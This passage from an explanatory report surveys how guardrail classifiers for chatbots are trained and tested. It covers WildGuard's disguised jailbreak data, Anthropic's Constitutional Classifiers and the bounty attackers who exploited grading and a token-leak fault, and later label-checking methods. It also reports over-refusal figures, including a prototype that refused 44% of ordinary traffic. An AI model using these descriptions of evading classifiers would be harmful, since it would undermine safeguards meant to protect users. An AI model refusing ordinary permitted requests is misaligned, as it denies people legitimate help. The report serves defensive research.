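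Rewriting can leave out the dangerous part of a request, so WildTeaming runs two small classifiers on each rewritten attack. One rejects attacks that have drifted off topic, and the other rejects those that have become low-risk. The language model then generates a replacement for each rejected attack. Against Vicuna, these checks reduced the average number of attempts per successful attack from 3.64 to 2.46. The checks were designed for harmful prompts, but the language model can also add something dangerous while disguising a harmless one.

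The same method produced WildJailbreak, a set of 262,000 prompts with responses for training chatbots. Its four parts are plain harmful, plain harmless, disguised harmful and disguised harmless prompts.

### Matched answers and the finished mix

WildGuard also classifies responses, so Rao and colleagues needed responses to train it on. They sent prompts to eight language models with an added instruction to comply or refuse, and kept one compliant response and one refusal for each of 17,821 prompts. The classifier therefore can't predict a refusal from the prompt alone.

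The WildGuard researchers also trained an early version of the classifier and studied its mistakes. Many involved answers that complied with a request but included warnings or caveats, so the researchers used GPT-4 to write more answers like these.

The finished training set, WildGuardTrain, has 86,759 items, of which 37,976 include an answer. The table counts each prompt once and leaves out the 3,501 items based on the early version's mistakes:

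| Source of prompts | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Generated, plain | 16,513 | 6,017 |
| Generated, disguised | 15,778 | 15,750 |
| Real conversations | 944 | 944 |
| Written by annotators | 2,130 | 7,361 |

Half of the disguised prompts are harmful, compared with 54% of all the prompts in the table. The classifier can therefore infer almost nothing about the label from disguise alone, which was the purpose of disguising harmless prompts too. The generated plain prompts are less balanced, with 73% harmful. The many harmless prompts from annotators partly offset this, but they may differ in style because they come from other sources.

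Some later developers did not keep this balance. *AprielGuard* lists about 72,000 unsafe and 21,000 safe adversarial examples in its training data. About 77% of the adversarial examples are unsafe, compared with 25% of the non-adversarial ones, so the guardrail could learn to treat an attack-like form as a sign of harm.

### How reliable the labels are

An instruction to comply doesn't guarantee a compliant answer, and a rewritten prompt may no longer fit its label. GPT-4 therefore labelled the generated items again for all three tasks, and the researchers moved any item that didn't match its intended category. They then had people label 500 items and compared the majority vote with GPT-4's label. For the separate test set, WildGuardTest, three annotators labelled every item, and the researchers measured their agreement with kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement):

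| Label | GPT-4 agrees with the majority vote (%) | Kappa between test annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt is harmful | 92 | 0.55 |
| Response is harmful | 82 | 0.50 |
| Response is a refusal | 95 | 0.72 |

GPT-4 agreed with people least often on response harm, which was also the label people found hardest. At an 18% disagreement rate, about 6,400 of the 35,642 generated items with answers would have a disputed response-harm label.

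A majority vote can be much more reliable than any one annotator, which may explain how GPT-4 matched the vote on 92% of prompts even though the annotators agreed only moderately with each other. The test set has nearly equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, so a kappa of 0.55 means that two annotators gave the same label about 78% of the time. They would agree about that often if each were right 87% of the time and made mistakes independently, and the majority of three such annotators would be right about 95% of the time. Real annotators probably make mistakes on the same ambiguous prompts, however, which would make the vote less reliable than this.

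Rao and colleagues don't give separate audit results for disguised prompts, where mistakes seem most likely. They rechecked the test labels only where GPT-4 disagreed with the annotators, so any correction brought the labels closer to GPT-4's judgement. This may slightly favour WildGuard, which learned from labels that GPT-4 had checked.

### What the disguised prompts added

The researchers trained WildGuard from Mistral-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model, and then repeated the training, leaving out a different part of the data each time. The table gives F1 for harmful prompts, in percent. The last two test collections contain no harmless prompts.

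| Test prompts | All data | Without disguised prompts | Without generated plain prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTest, disguised | 85.5 | 77.1 | 85.7 |
| WildGuardTest, plain | 91.7 | 90.7 | 93.4 |
| ToxicChat | 70.8 | 71.1 | 75.3 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 72.1 | 75.3 | 73.5 |
| AegisSafetyTest | 89.4 | 90.9 | 90.6 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 99.5 | 99.0 | 99.5 |
| HarmBench | 98.9 | 86.7 | 79.3 |
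| Average of the five public sets | 86.1 | 84.6 | 83.6 |

Training WildGuard without the disguised prompts lowered its F1 on disguised test prompts by 8.4 points. It also cut the training data by about half, but that probably doesn't explain the drop, because removing the generated plain prompts (about 31,500 items) left the score on disguised prompts unchanged. The choice of language model doesn't matter much either, since six versions of WildGuard built on different models scored between 84.2% and 85.5%.

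Even when trained without the disguised prompts, WildGuard scored 31 points higher than Llama Guard 2 on the disguised test, so most of its lead over older classifiers comes from something else. The rest of its training data probably accounts for much of the lead. WildGuard's definition of harm also matches the test's, while Llama Guard 2 was built around a different one.

When the researchers removed the disguised prompts, the average on public benchmarks fell by 1.5 points, but only because F1 on HarmBench fell by 12.2 points. Without HarmBench, the average would have risen from 83.0% to 84.1%. All of the HarmBench prompts are harmful, so F1 converts directly to recall, as it did for AdvBench. The share of missed requests rose from about 2% to 23%. The HarmBench prompts in this test are plain requests, so this result doesn't show that the disguised prompts made WildGuard better at recognizing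 disguised harm.

The version trained without disguised prompts did better on all three public test sets that include harmless prompts and worse on both that don't. One explanation is that training on disguised prompts makes WildGuard quicker to flag, which can raise but not lower its score on a test without harmless prompts. Rao and colleagues report only F1 for these tests, so readers can't check this explanation against precision and recall.

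The comparison closest to a test on held-out attacks uses HarmBench responses, most of which answer jailbreaks produced by other automatic methods. Training without the disguised prompts lowered WildGuard's F1 on this test from 86.3% to 85.8%. The classifier may not have needed to recognise the disguise, because it could also read the response. Still, in these comparisons the disguised prompts gave a large benefit only on disguises from the same pipeline.

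### One refusal in 250

The fall in attack success from 79.8% to 2.4% comes from a trial with Tulu 2, a chatbot with 7 billion parameters. If WildGuard judged either the prompt or the answer harmful, the system replaced the answer with a refusal. GPT-4 then judged whether the chatbot had complied, so an attack counted as successful if the chatbot answered a harmful prompt, whatever the answer contained.

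The trial used 2,000 harmful and 250 harmless disguised prompts. With WildGuard, refusals of harmless prompts rose from 0.0% to 0.4%, which is a single prompt. With so few harmless prompts, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate extends to about 2.2%. The other classifiers let more attacks succeed and caused more refusals of harmless prompts. With Llama Guard 2, 53.1% of attacks succeeded and the model refused 0.8% of harmless prompts. With the strictest alternative, 12.4% of attacks succeeded, but the model refused 16.0% of harmless prompts.

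All 2,250 prompts came from WildJailbreak's validation set. WildTeaming had disguised them with tactics mined from the same conversations as the tactics in WildGuard's training data. WildGuardTest is also a split of the generated data. The prompts may be new, but Rao and colleagues don't report keeping any tactics out of training. Both results therefore measure robustness to familiar kinds of disguise, much as Kim and colleagues' tests with random words measured robustness to familiar noise.

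Another result from the trial fits this reading. When the researchers trained Tulu 2 itself on WildJailbreak and used no classifier, 2.3% of attacks succeeded and the model refused 1.2% of harmless prompts. Training the model and adding a classifier worked almost equally well against attacks that resembled the training data.

### Newer attacks and ordinary traffic

In Young's comparison of ten guardrails, WildGuard had 87.1% accuracy on public prompts and 41.5% (plus or minus about 8 points) on the 145 newly written ones. Many of the public jailbreaks were prompts users had shared in 2022 and 2023. The conversations WildTeaming mined may well include similar ones, which would make the public part of the test easier for WildGuard.

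It also wrongly flagged 8.2% of harmless prompts, most of them ordinary conversations, compared with one in 250 in the filtering trial. At that rate, the service imagined earlier would have about 82,000 false alarms among its 999,000 harmless messages. The rate is approximate because the harmless prompts from Young's sources add up to 610, while the paper gives a total of 510.

*CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026) tested guardrails on eight datasets. WildGuard's average accuracy was 86%, the highest of the nine fine-tuned guardrails. It caught all 50 harmful answers produced by an adaptive attack, but that set, like AdvBench, has no harmless examples and so can't measure false positives. On 270 real conversations from ToxicChat, WildGuard's accuracy was only 66%. No system in the comparison exceeded 77% on that dataset, so difficult labels may be part of the reason.

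Neither study sets the guardrails to the same false-positive rate, so their detection rates are hard to compare. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, equalized the false-positive rates by choosing each guardrail's threshold so that it flagged 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts from real users. Karne then tested the guardrails on 647 harmful requests at three levels of explicitness. The indirect version implies the aim without stating it. Language models and people checked that the versions were requests for the same thing.

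The requests went to Gemma 4, a recent Google chatbot. It refused 344 of them in their blunt version but answered a softer one. The last column gives the number of these that the guardrail missed in a version that Gemma 4 answered:

| Guardrail | Indirect, flagged (%) | Direct, flagged (%) | Blunt, flagged (%) | Missed, of 344 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 15 | 77 | 94 | 321 |
| Qwen3Guard, 8B | 40 | 89 | 99 | 245 |
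| WildGuard | 54 | 88 | 99 | 177 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 120B | 59 | 74 | 76 | 153 |

WildGuard missed about half of the 344 indirectly worded requests, but this is a good result for a classifier from 2024, and only a far larger guardrail missed fewer. Indirect wording is a much simpler change than a combination of up to seven tactics, but training on elaborate disguises evidently didn't teach WildGuard to recognise the same intention in mild language.

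Training on disguised prompts that still make sense also doesn't prepare a classifier for noise. *AnchorRep* (2026), a study of a defence against jailbreaks, used WildGuard to judge chatbots' answers and found that WildGuard labelled 71% of garbled outputs as unsafe. WildGuard's training data has no part devoted to garbled text. The classifier also can't follow an attack across several turns, because it takes one prompt and one response as input.

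Other developers have reused WildGuard's training data. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) trained a guardrail called Arbiter on WildGuardMix, the combined training and test collection, and reports that it wrongly flagged 4.8% of XSTest's harmless prompts. This test partly resembled Arbiter's training data, although the paper describes it as out-of-domain, because WildGuard used XSTest's categories to generate undisguised harmless prompts that look harmful.

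### Disguising only one class

Rao and colleagues removed harmful and harmless disguised prompts together, so their comparison doesn't show what the harmless half contributes. Karne tested this separation with the three levels of explicitness, by giving Qwen3Guard further training on different mixtures. All the mixtures also contained harmless prompts from real users. In the table, "caught" refers to 105 new harmful requests that Gemma 4 answers when the wording is indirect:

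| Further training | Indirect harmful requests caught (%) | Indirect harmless prompts flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.8 | 0.6 |
| Harmful requests in their original wording | 42.2 | 0.2 |
| Harmful requests at all three levels | 97.8 | 16.1 |
| Harmful and harmless prompts at all three levels | 88.9 | 1.1 |

When only the harmful requests were rewritten, the guardrail caught nearly all harmful prompts but also flagged about one in six indirectly worded harmless ones. Rewriting the harmless prompts too removed most of these false alarms but lowered detection by nine points. These rewrites are milder than WildGuard's disguises, but the result supports Rao and colleagues' decision to disguise both classes.

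Harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones can cause the opposite error if the training data has no harmful prompts in the same style. Karne added 1,350 such harmless prompts to the mixture with harmful requests in their original wording. The guardrail then caught only 3.5% of indirect harmful requests, down from 42.2%, because it had learned to treat indirect wording as a sign of safety. When the mixture already contained both classes at all three levels, the same addition left detection of these requests at about 91%. But average recall on 24 other sets of harmful prompts fell from 55% to 44%, the same as before any further training.

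## Anthropic's classifiers trained on data generated from written rules

Rao and colleagues took WildGuard's disguises from jailbreaks that users had already written. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude chatbots, instead started with written rules for what its classifiers should block and allow. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues call these rules a constitution and use a language model to generate training dialogues from them. When a new danger appears, developers can change the rules and generate new data without waiting for people to write examples.

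The paper covers two systems. People spent thousands of hours attacking the first, a prototype that refused too many harmless requests to be practical. The researchers then built a more usable system but tested it mainly on automatically generated jailbreaks.

### Lists of forbidden and permitted topics

The usable system screens only for help with chemical weapons. Its forbidden list covers acquiring, producing and weaponising the chemicals on Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention, as well as evading controls on dangerous chemicals.

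The permitted list includes harmless chemistry, such as how soap and batteries work, and ordinary topics such as diet charts and string theory. It also includes harmful topics unrelated to chemistry, such as counterfeiting money. A "harmless" label therefore means only that a dialogue doesn't help with chemical weapons. Anthropic has to rely on the chatbot's own training or other safeguards to handle requests about counterfeiting.

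Some permitted topics reuse words from the forbidden list, which includes purification, scaling up production and developing release systems. The permitted topics include purifying natural gas, scaling up agricultural production and developing release systems for computer programs. These examples presumably keep the classifier from treating the words themselves as signs of harm, as minimal edits did in the hate-speech project.

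### Turning rules into dialogues

The researchers generate the dialogues with a "helpful-only" model, which was trained to follow instructions but not trained to refuse harmful ones. It writes queries on the topics in both lists, then harmful and harmless answers to them. Even this model sometimes refuses, so another language model finds and removes the refusals. If a refusal stayed in the data as an example of a harmful answer, the classifier could learn to flag refusals.

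Rao and colleagues had people check a sample of WildGuard's labels. Sharma and colleagues describe only automatic filters for their training data and withhold some details for security reasons, so the share of wrong labels in their data is unknown.

The researchers then augment the dialogues by translating and paraphrasing them, varying the system prompt (the developer's instructions at the start of a conversation) and applying known jailbreaking techniques, alone or in combination. The prototype's training data included augmented examples of both harmful and harmless dialogues, which should keep the classifier from treating the augmentation itself as proof of harm. The paper doesn't give the proportions.

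These changes alter a query much more than rule-based typos do, so they are more likely to change its meaning. For the test prompts, the researchers sent each altered prompt to the helpful-only model and compared its answer with its answer to the original query. If the two answers didn't overlap enough, they discarded the prompt. They don't describe the same check for the augmented training data.

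Anthropic also trains the classifiers on ordinary, harmless queries and answers, which it collected from contractors rather than from its customers' conversations.

Some labels depend on a message's form, not its topic. The input classifier reads each dialogue together with written instructions to flag any attempt to teach the chatbot a cipher, whatever the cipher conceals, and any dialogue too garbled to understand. Under these rules, flagging a harmless message in code is correct. BAND labels as "safe" a harmless message that contains random words, but a person can still read that message. A developer who combined both kinds of data would have to decide how much noise makes a message unreadable.

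### Attacks written by a language model

The researchers also generate attacks by automated red teaming, in which one language model tries to jailbreak another. They give the helpful-only model a forbidden query and descriptions of known techniques, and ask it for a new attack. For long or multi-turn attacks, the model first outlines the whole conversation and then fills in each stage separately. Successful attacks become examples in later prompts, so the attacks can improve without anyone retraining the generator against the classifier.

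At first, the researchers counted an attack as successful if it drew a harmful answer instead of a refusal. Training on all such attacks made the classifiers flag too many harmless prompts. Many of the attacks had drawn an answer to a different question and only added noise to the training data. The researchers then compared each answer with the helpful-only model's answer to the original query, and kept only attacks where the two overlapped enough.

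Because every attack produced this way is harmful, the researchers added a nearly equal number of harmless conversations about the same dangerous subjects. In one example, the user asks whether international law bans chemical weapons. The attacks and the harmless conversations together generally made up less than 2% of the training examples.

This data improved the prototype's classifiers. The researchers left it out of the later system because, in preliminary experiments, the harmless conversations were too similar to the forbidden topics and made the labels less reliable. Automated red teaming therefore did not contribute to the later system's results, although that system's augmented data included known jailbreaking techniques.

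### Learning from unfinished answers

A chatbot displays its answer while still writing it, so the output classifier has to judge incomplete text. After each token, the classifier estimates the probability that the full answer will be harmful. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the system stops the answer.

Each training answer has only one label, y, which is 1 if the full answer is harmful and 0 otherwise. The loss compares this label with a prediction at every token and adds up the errors:

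L = λ · L_next + Σ BCE(y, p_t), summed over the tokens t = 1, …, T

T is the number of tokens and p_t is the prediction after t of them. BCE is the same formula as the loss for Kim and colleagues' classifier, but with p_t in place of q and without the weight w. L_next is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token, which discourages the model from losing its general knowledge of language, and λ sets its weight. The prediction p_t combines the current score s_t with the highest score so far:

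p_t = (1 − ω) · s_t + ω · max(s_1, …, s_t)

The weight ω is 0 at the start of training and rises steadily to 1 by the time training is three-quarters complete. Suppose the scores on a four-token answer are 0.1, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.3. Without the L_next term, the loss is:

| Correct label | Current score only (ω = 0) | Highest score so far (ω = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 5.22 | 4.12 |
| Harmless | 2.99 | 4.93 |

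When ω is 1, the prediction stays at 0.9 for the fourth token. If the answer is harmful, the classifier gets no extra penalty for lowering its score after it has found the harm. If the answer is harmless, the false alarm counts at both the third and fourth tokens. This matches how the system works in use, where a low score can't restore an answer that an earlier high score stopped. The researchers don't train this way from the start because only the highest-scoring token would then guide the updates, which can make training unstable.

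A remaining problem is that every part of a harmful answer gets the label "harmful", including a harmless introduction. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham et al.) gives the example of two answers that begin identically, but only one later becomes harmful. The usual loss pushes the score for their shared opening towards 0.5, even though the opening is harmless.

They therefore average the probe's scores over 16 tokens before converting them to probabilities, and give each position a weight that grows exponentially with this average. Positions with a low average get little weight, so the probe is penalized only slightly for giving the opening a low score, but heavily for a confident false alarm. The averaging and the weighting each reduced the share of attacks that got through, and using both reduced it most.

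An output classifier can also stop a harmful answer too late. Sharma and colleagues tested this on about 10,000 answers to jailbreak prompts, and the later system blocked 96.7% of them. When they cut each answer at the point where the output classifier would have stopped it, a language model classified 117 of the shortened answers as harmful, so the system acted too late in about 1.2% of all attempts.

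### The prototype and its human attackers

Anthropic recruited attackers through HackerOne, a company that runs programmes that pay outsiders for finding security flaws. Anthropic invited 405 people, about 183 of whom took part actively, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a method that works on the great majority of questions in a field. The attackers tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. The researchers estimate that the attackers spent 4,720 hours on this, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417, so they claim only "over 3,000".

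A language model graded the answers by comparing them with points the helpful-only model usually included. None of the 113 reports attackers submitted answered all ten questions with at least half of the helpful-only model's detail, and nine reports answered more than six questions at that level. When the required detail was similar to the helpful-only model's, no report answered more than five.

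Attackers achieved some of these successes by exploiting the grading. They asked a milder question than the original, or obtained very long answers that happened to include many of the expected points. Sharma and colleagues believe that many of the high-scoring answers were much less useful than the helpful-only model's.

But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chatbot site. A classifier that blocks so many conversations will stop many attacks even if it is poor at telling them apart from harmless requests. The human testing is therefore weak evidence of how robust the prototype would have been at a usable threshold.

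The researchers later ran a random tenth of the attackers' prompts on several versions of the chatbot:

| Version | Successful attacks (%) |
|---|---|
| Helpful-only model | about 16 |
| Model with ordinary safety training | about 14 |
| With the input classifier added | 2 |
| With both classifiers added | 0.5 |

The helpful-only model's rate is low, probably because attackers changed the questions so much to get past the classifiers that the answers no longer contained the expected information. Improved classifiers for the same dangers did better still on these prompts and refused only about 1.74% of ordinary traffic. But the attackers had written the prompts to beat the prototype, so the test did not include attacks aimed at the improved classifiers' own weaknesses.

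Accounts differ on whether anyone found a universal jailbreak. The 2025 paper mentions one apparent case, which depended on a software fault that let up to 128 tokens through after the classifier had flagged the answer. Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary of the later work for general readers, reports that participants in a bug bounty programme found one against the first generation of classifiers. It doesn't identify the programme, so this may have been a different test.

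### The later system and its synthetic tests

For the later system, the researchers trained both classifiers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, and used them to protect the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They built the test attacks by combining published jailbreaks, methods from internal testing and changes such as translation. A held-out set of 5,681 prompts used methods that had not been used to augment the training data, including some entirely new ones.

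Anthropic reports that the classifiers cut the share of held-out jailbreaks that succeeded against the chatbot from 86% to 4.4%.

The classifiers increased computation by 23.7%. In a random sample of 5,000 real conversations, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations (the 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.2 to 0.6 points). False alarms were more common in conversations close to the forbidden subject. In 1,000 chemistry conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, the chatbot itself refused 3.6% and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%.

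All the attacks were based on the same ten questions about chemical weapons, so the thousands of prompts covered many disguises but few harmful subjects. The researchers also chose the decision thresholds that caught the most attacks in their jailbreak dataset while keeping false alarms below set limits. If that dataset included the held-out prompts, the result would be somewhat optimistic, though choosing only two thresholds is unlikely to cause much overfitting to thousands of prompts.

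The output classifier's test was also less unfamiliar than it sounds, because the classifier reads only the chatbot's answer, and an unusual prompt can draw a harmful answer that looks ordinary. Output classifiers did better on the held-out attacks than on familiar ones. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the new attacks tended to make the chatbot's answers worse, which made those answers look more suspicious.

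### Which parts of the data mattered

In the clearest test of the generated data, the researchers trained classifiers without the dialogues generated from the permitted list but kept the pool of ordinary harmless text. Adding the dialogues improved robustness by over 40%.

Training on harmless examples helps a classifier catch attacks because it lets the developer lower the threshold, which has to be high enough to let harmless messages through. Suppose harmless chemistry questions score up to 0.8. With a threshold above 0.8, an attack that scores 0.6 gets through. If training on more harmless chemistry lowers those questions' scores to at most 0.3, the developer can set the threshold at 0.4 and catch the same attack.

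Removing any one part of the permitted list also made the classifiers worse, especially the output classifier. So dialogues about diet charts and counterfeiting helped even though the pool already contained plenty of harmless text. In preliminary experiments, the researchers found that they could reduce false alarms by adding topics that an earlier version had wrongly flagged to the permitted list and retraining.

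At a fixed false-positive rate, classifiers trained on more data caught substantially more attacks. Using more kinds of augmentation also generally helped, in an experiment with a quarter of the training data. The paper shows the sizes of these effects only in graphs.

The later system's much lower refusal rate can't be attributed to the data alone, because the researchers also changed the training settings, the thresholds, the underlying model and the range of dangers to detect. Larger classifiers were more robust in a separate comparison that held the amount of training data constant. A model trained only to predict text also made a better classifier than one that already had safety training. Sharma and colleagues suspect that safety training leaves a model with broader criteria for harm that conflict with the written rules, such as treating all discussion of explosives as harmful.

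The paper shows that training on the generated data works better than just describing the task. The trained Haiku classifiers stopped more jailbreaks than the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet did when given written instructions and 32 examples from the training data. But the paper doesn't compare these classifiers with the same model trained on human-written dialogues or on disguises taken from real users, so it doesn't show whether written rules produce better training data than those sources.

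### What changed in the 2026 follow-up

Cunningham and colleagues changed the classifiers more than the training data. They generated the data by the same method, with rules covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The exchange classifier needed no special training because they used the input classifier on prompts and answers together.

For the probe, the researchers replaced the yes-or-no labels with scores from a larger classifier, which can reflect uncertainty about borderline examples. The yes-or-no labels worked about as well. They trained the probe on only about a quarter of the data, and more examples didn't improve it. This may be because a linear probe has far fewer adjustable parameters than a language model.

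Anthropic tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from attackers whose work was not in any classifier's training data. This split guards against a problem Vidgen and colleagues had found, which is that a classifier can learn the habits of particular writers. At a threshold that flagged 0.1% of WildChat conversations, the probe let through about 1.4% of the attacks. It also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did.

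The researchers compared four complete systems:

| System | Relative computing cost | Serious vulnerabilities found | Attackers' queries | Ordinary traffic refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036 |
| Probe, then probe and larger classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050 |

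Anthropic says the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% is 87% lower than the original system's 0.38%, reported in the 2025 paper. But when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design, it refused only 0.073% of traffic, and the final system's rate is about a third lower than that. Most of the 87% drop therefore came from something other than the exchange classifier and the probe. The two figures also measure different things. The 0.38% is the increase over the chatbot's own refusals in a sample of conversations, while the 0.05% is the share of all queries that the classifiers flagged in a month. The two intermediate systems had lower refusal rates than the final one.

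The evidence on robustness is encouraging but limited by the small number of vulnerabilities. At the older design's rate, attackers would have found about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 queries. If each query had the same small, independent chance of success, they would still find one or none about 12% of the time. The comparison is also less exact because the researchers replaced four of the eight target questions and changed the rewards before testing the last two systems.

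No attacker in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for either of the last two systems. But experts outside the programme, using automated tools and considerable effort, found some for the version with two classifiers and no probe, so the bounty results alone would have made that system look safer than it was.

### Training without jailbreaks

Before settling on classifiers, Sharma and colleagues tried training the chatbot itself on successful attacks. In preliminary experiments, the improvement did not reliably carry over from one setting to another, such as from ordinary text to computer code.

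Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional Adapters*, report a similar difficulty. They first trained adapters, which are small sets of added parameters that change how a chatbot behaves while its original parameters stay fixed, and a related method that alters the chatbot's internal activations. The training data were blocked harmful requests and successful jailbreaks from the WildTeaming project. The results generalised poorly to unseen jailbreaks, though the paper gives no figures.

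They then had Claude Opus 5, a recent Anthropic model, write about 18,000 documents that contain no harmful requests or jailbreaks. Most are stories about an AI character that follows Claude's constitution, which here means a long statement of the values Anthropic wants Claude to have, not a list of topics to block. For comparison, they generated a similar set from a handbook about careful work. They trained an adapter on each set and subtracted the handbook adapter from the constitution adapter, which removed effects of the writing style the two sets share.

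With the resulting adapters, Qwen3.5-4B, a chatbot with about 4 billion parameters, stopped about 30 percentage points more multi-turn attacks than it did without them. Refusals also rose by 10 to 18 percentage points on two sets of harmless prompts that chatbots tend to refuse by mistake, which is a large increase by the standards of Anthropic's classifiers.

The jailbreak data that failed with the adapters might still work for a classifier, which only has to recognise harm, whereas an adapter has to change what the chatbot writes. The adapters were also tiny, with about 200,000 parameters each before subtraction, and may have had too little capacity to learn from varied attacks. Anthropic's much larger classifiers trained on dialogues altered with known jailbreaking techniques and stopped most of the held-out attacks.

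## Checking the labels of generated borderline examples

Borderline examples teach a classifier the boundary between harmless and harmful content, but a small rewrite can move an example across that boundary while its label stays the same. Unreliable labels are a common problem for developers who generate these examples, and they led Anthropic to leave automated red teaming out of its later system.

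A low overall error rate can hide a high error rate among borderline items. Suppose a language model generates 10,000 labelled items and 5% of the labels, or 500, are wrong. If all the errors are among 2,000 borderline items, a quarter of the borderline labels are wrong. The other 8,000 labels are correct, but those items are the least useful for training the classifier.

The developer could have another model label the borderline items and discard any item where the two labels differ. In the table, each checker agrees with 80% of the correct labels. An independent checker also agrees with 20% of the wrong ones, while the last checker agrees with 60% because it makes many of the same mistakes as the generator.

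| Check | Correct labels kept | Wrong labels kept | Share wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,500 | 500 | 25 |
| One independent checker | 1,200 | 100 | 8 |
| Two independent checkers, both must agree | 960 | 20 | 2 |
| One checker with similar mistakes | 1,200 | 300 | 20 |

Two independent checkers remove nearly all the wrong labels, but they also discard 36% of the correctly labelled items, probably including many of the hardest. The checker that resembles the generator discards 500 items and leaves a fifth of the remaining labels wrong.

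### One model's judgement

The simplest check is to have one capable model label everything again. In *Protect* (2025), which describes guardrails for businesses, a "teacher" model changed about 21% of the original labels, mostly by clearing items originally marked as violations. This shows how often the two sets of labels differed, but not how often the teacher was right.

A single answer also gives little sign of how uncertain the model is. In *SEA-Guard*, Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2026) generated training data about Southeast Asian cultures and had a model judge each item ten times, reasoning afresh each time. The model chose from five grades, from safe (0) to harmful (1), and the researchers averaged its ten scores. They labelled an item "safe" if its average was below 0.33, "harmful" if it was above 0.66, and "sensitive" if it was in between. For example, six judgements of 0.5 and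 four of 0.75 average 0.6, so the item is "sensitive".

Having a model label the same example ten times shows whether its answers vary, but not whether it consistently misunderstands the example. A model that always misreads a local custom, for instance, will give the same wrong label all ten times.

### Agreement among models

*SingGuard-NSFA* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) used different models to generate and check its data. The guardrail, from the Chinese company Ant Group, screens the requests and responses of AI agents, which can run programs and change files as well as write text. The researchers listed 185 kinds of risk and gave the descriptions to 74 open language models, which wrote pairs of risky and harmless examples with similar wording. One risky request in the list asks for pi to a million decimal places, which would waste computing power, and its harmless counterpart asks for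 the first 100 digits. A request for 20,000 digits would be harder to label, and the researchers told the generators to leave out any example whose label was uncertain.

The data then went through several rounds of checking:

1. A model with 122 billion parameters labelled each example, and the researchers discarded those where its label differed from the generator's.
2. They used some of the remaining risky examples as seeds for a second round of generation, which they checked in the same way.
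3. They translated every English example into Chinese and one of 131 other languages, and discarded translations whose label had changed.
4. A larger model, with 397 billion parameters, labelled everything again, and the researchers discarded any remaining disagreements.

This left 935,405 queries and 274,034 responses. A wrong label could remain only if both checking models made the same mistake as the generator. However, both checking models are Qwen3.5 models, as are the base models of the finished guardrails, and 30 of the 74 generators also belong to the Qwen family. A mistake common to that family could therefore pass every check.

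Li and colleagues don't report how many examples each stage rejected, so we can't tell how many borderline cases were lost. They also didn't train a guardrail without the checks. Their data ablation compares only the two rounds of generation. Training on either round alone changed the largest model's F1 on their own test queries by less than half a point.

The paper doesn't give false-positive rates, but they can be calculated. The number of false alarms is:

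recall × harmful examples × (1 / precision − 1)

For the largest model (9 billion parameters), this gives about 1,430 false alarms among 33,957 harmless queries (4%) in the researchers' own test, and about 375 among 1,120 (33%) on queries adapted from five public datasets. The guardrail caught about 98% of harmful queries in both tests, so the difference in performance is almost entirely in false alarms.

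Some of those "false alarms" may be correct, because the labels on the adapted queries are doubtful. The researchers chose the original requests because each had an identifiable risk, yet a vote among seven models labelled about a third of the finished test set harmless. They planned to discard an item as ambiguous unless at least four models agreed. But with seven yes-or-no votes, at least four always agree, so the rule can discard an item only if a model fails to give a usable answer.

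The researchers' own test has a different weakness, because its seven voting models include the two that checked the training data. If those two and two others make the same mistake, the guardrail can learn it in training and then be marked correct for repeating it on the test. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their results on their own tests may be inflated.

Requiring models to agree on a label can also push the errors in one direction. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) had three models mark the unsafe words in prompts, and counted a word as unsafe only if all three marked it. A classifier trained on these labels identified unsafe words much less well than one trained on labels from the paper's own method. One likely reason is that the rule labels a word safe whenever the models disagree, so it misses unsafe words that only two of them recognise.

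### Debate between models

*BARRED* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) deliberately generates borderline cases and has models argue about the labels. The method, developed at the company Plurai, starts from a written policy and 10 to 30 unlabelled examples. It uses one model, GPT-5-mini, for all the generating and checking.

The model first splits the policy into "dimensions", the features that could affect whether a case breaks it. For a rule against revealing employees' GPS coordinates, one dimension might be what the coordinates refer to. The model then lists possible values for each dimension with estimated probabilities, which makes it more likely to include unusual ones. In the GPS example, one value is landmarks with no link to any employee. The program picks a dimension, a value and a target label at random, and the model writes a borderline case to fit them.

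Next, an "advocate" argues that the target label is correct. Two judges label the case, one instructed to catch as many violations as possible and the other to be strict about what counts as one. If either judge doesn't accept the target label, both read the other arguments and may change their verdicts in a second round. The debate is called asymmetric because only the judges can change their positions. If either judge still doesn't accept the label, the model rewrites the case in response to the objections, and the debate starts again. The program discards a case that keeps failing.

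In one example, the target label was "no employee location revealed", but the generated dialogue gave the names and coordinates of three technicians. Both judges rejected the label. In the rewritten version, the chatbot refused to share the technicians' locations and gave the coordinates of two service centres instead, so the label was correct.

Rewriting can also make a case easier. Another dialogue was meant to test whether similar questions with opposite meanings count as repeats. A user asked three questions about how adding or removing parts of a combined bet affects the payout. The judges disagreed in the first round and swapped verdicts in the second. The rewrite replaced one question with an unrelated one. The judges could now agree, but only two similar questions remained, so the case no longer tested whether all three counted as repeats.

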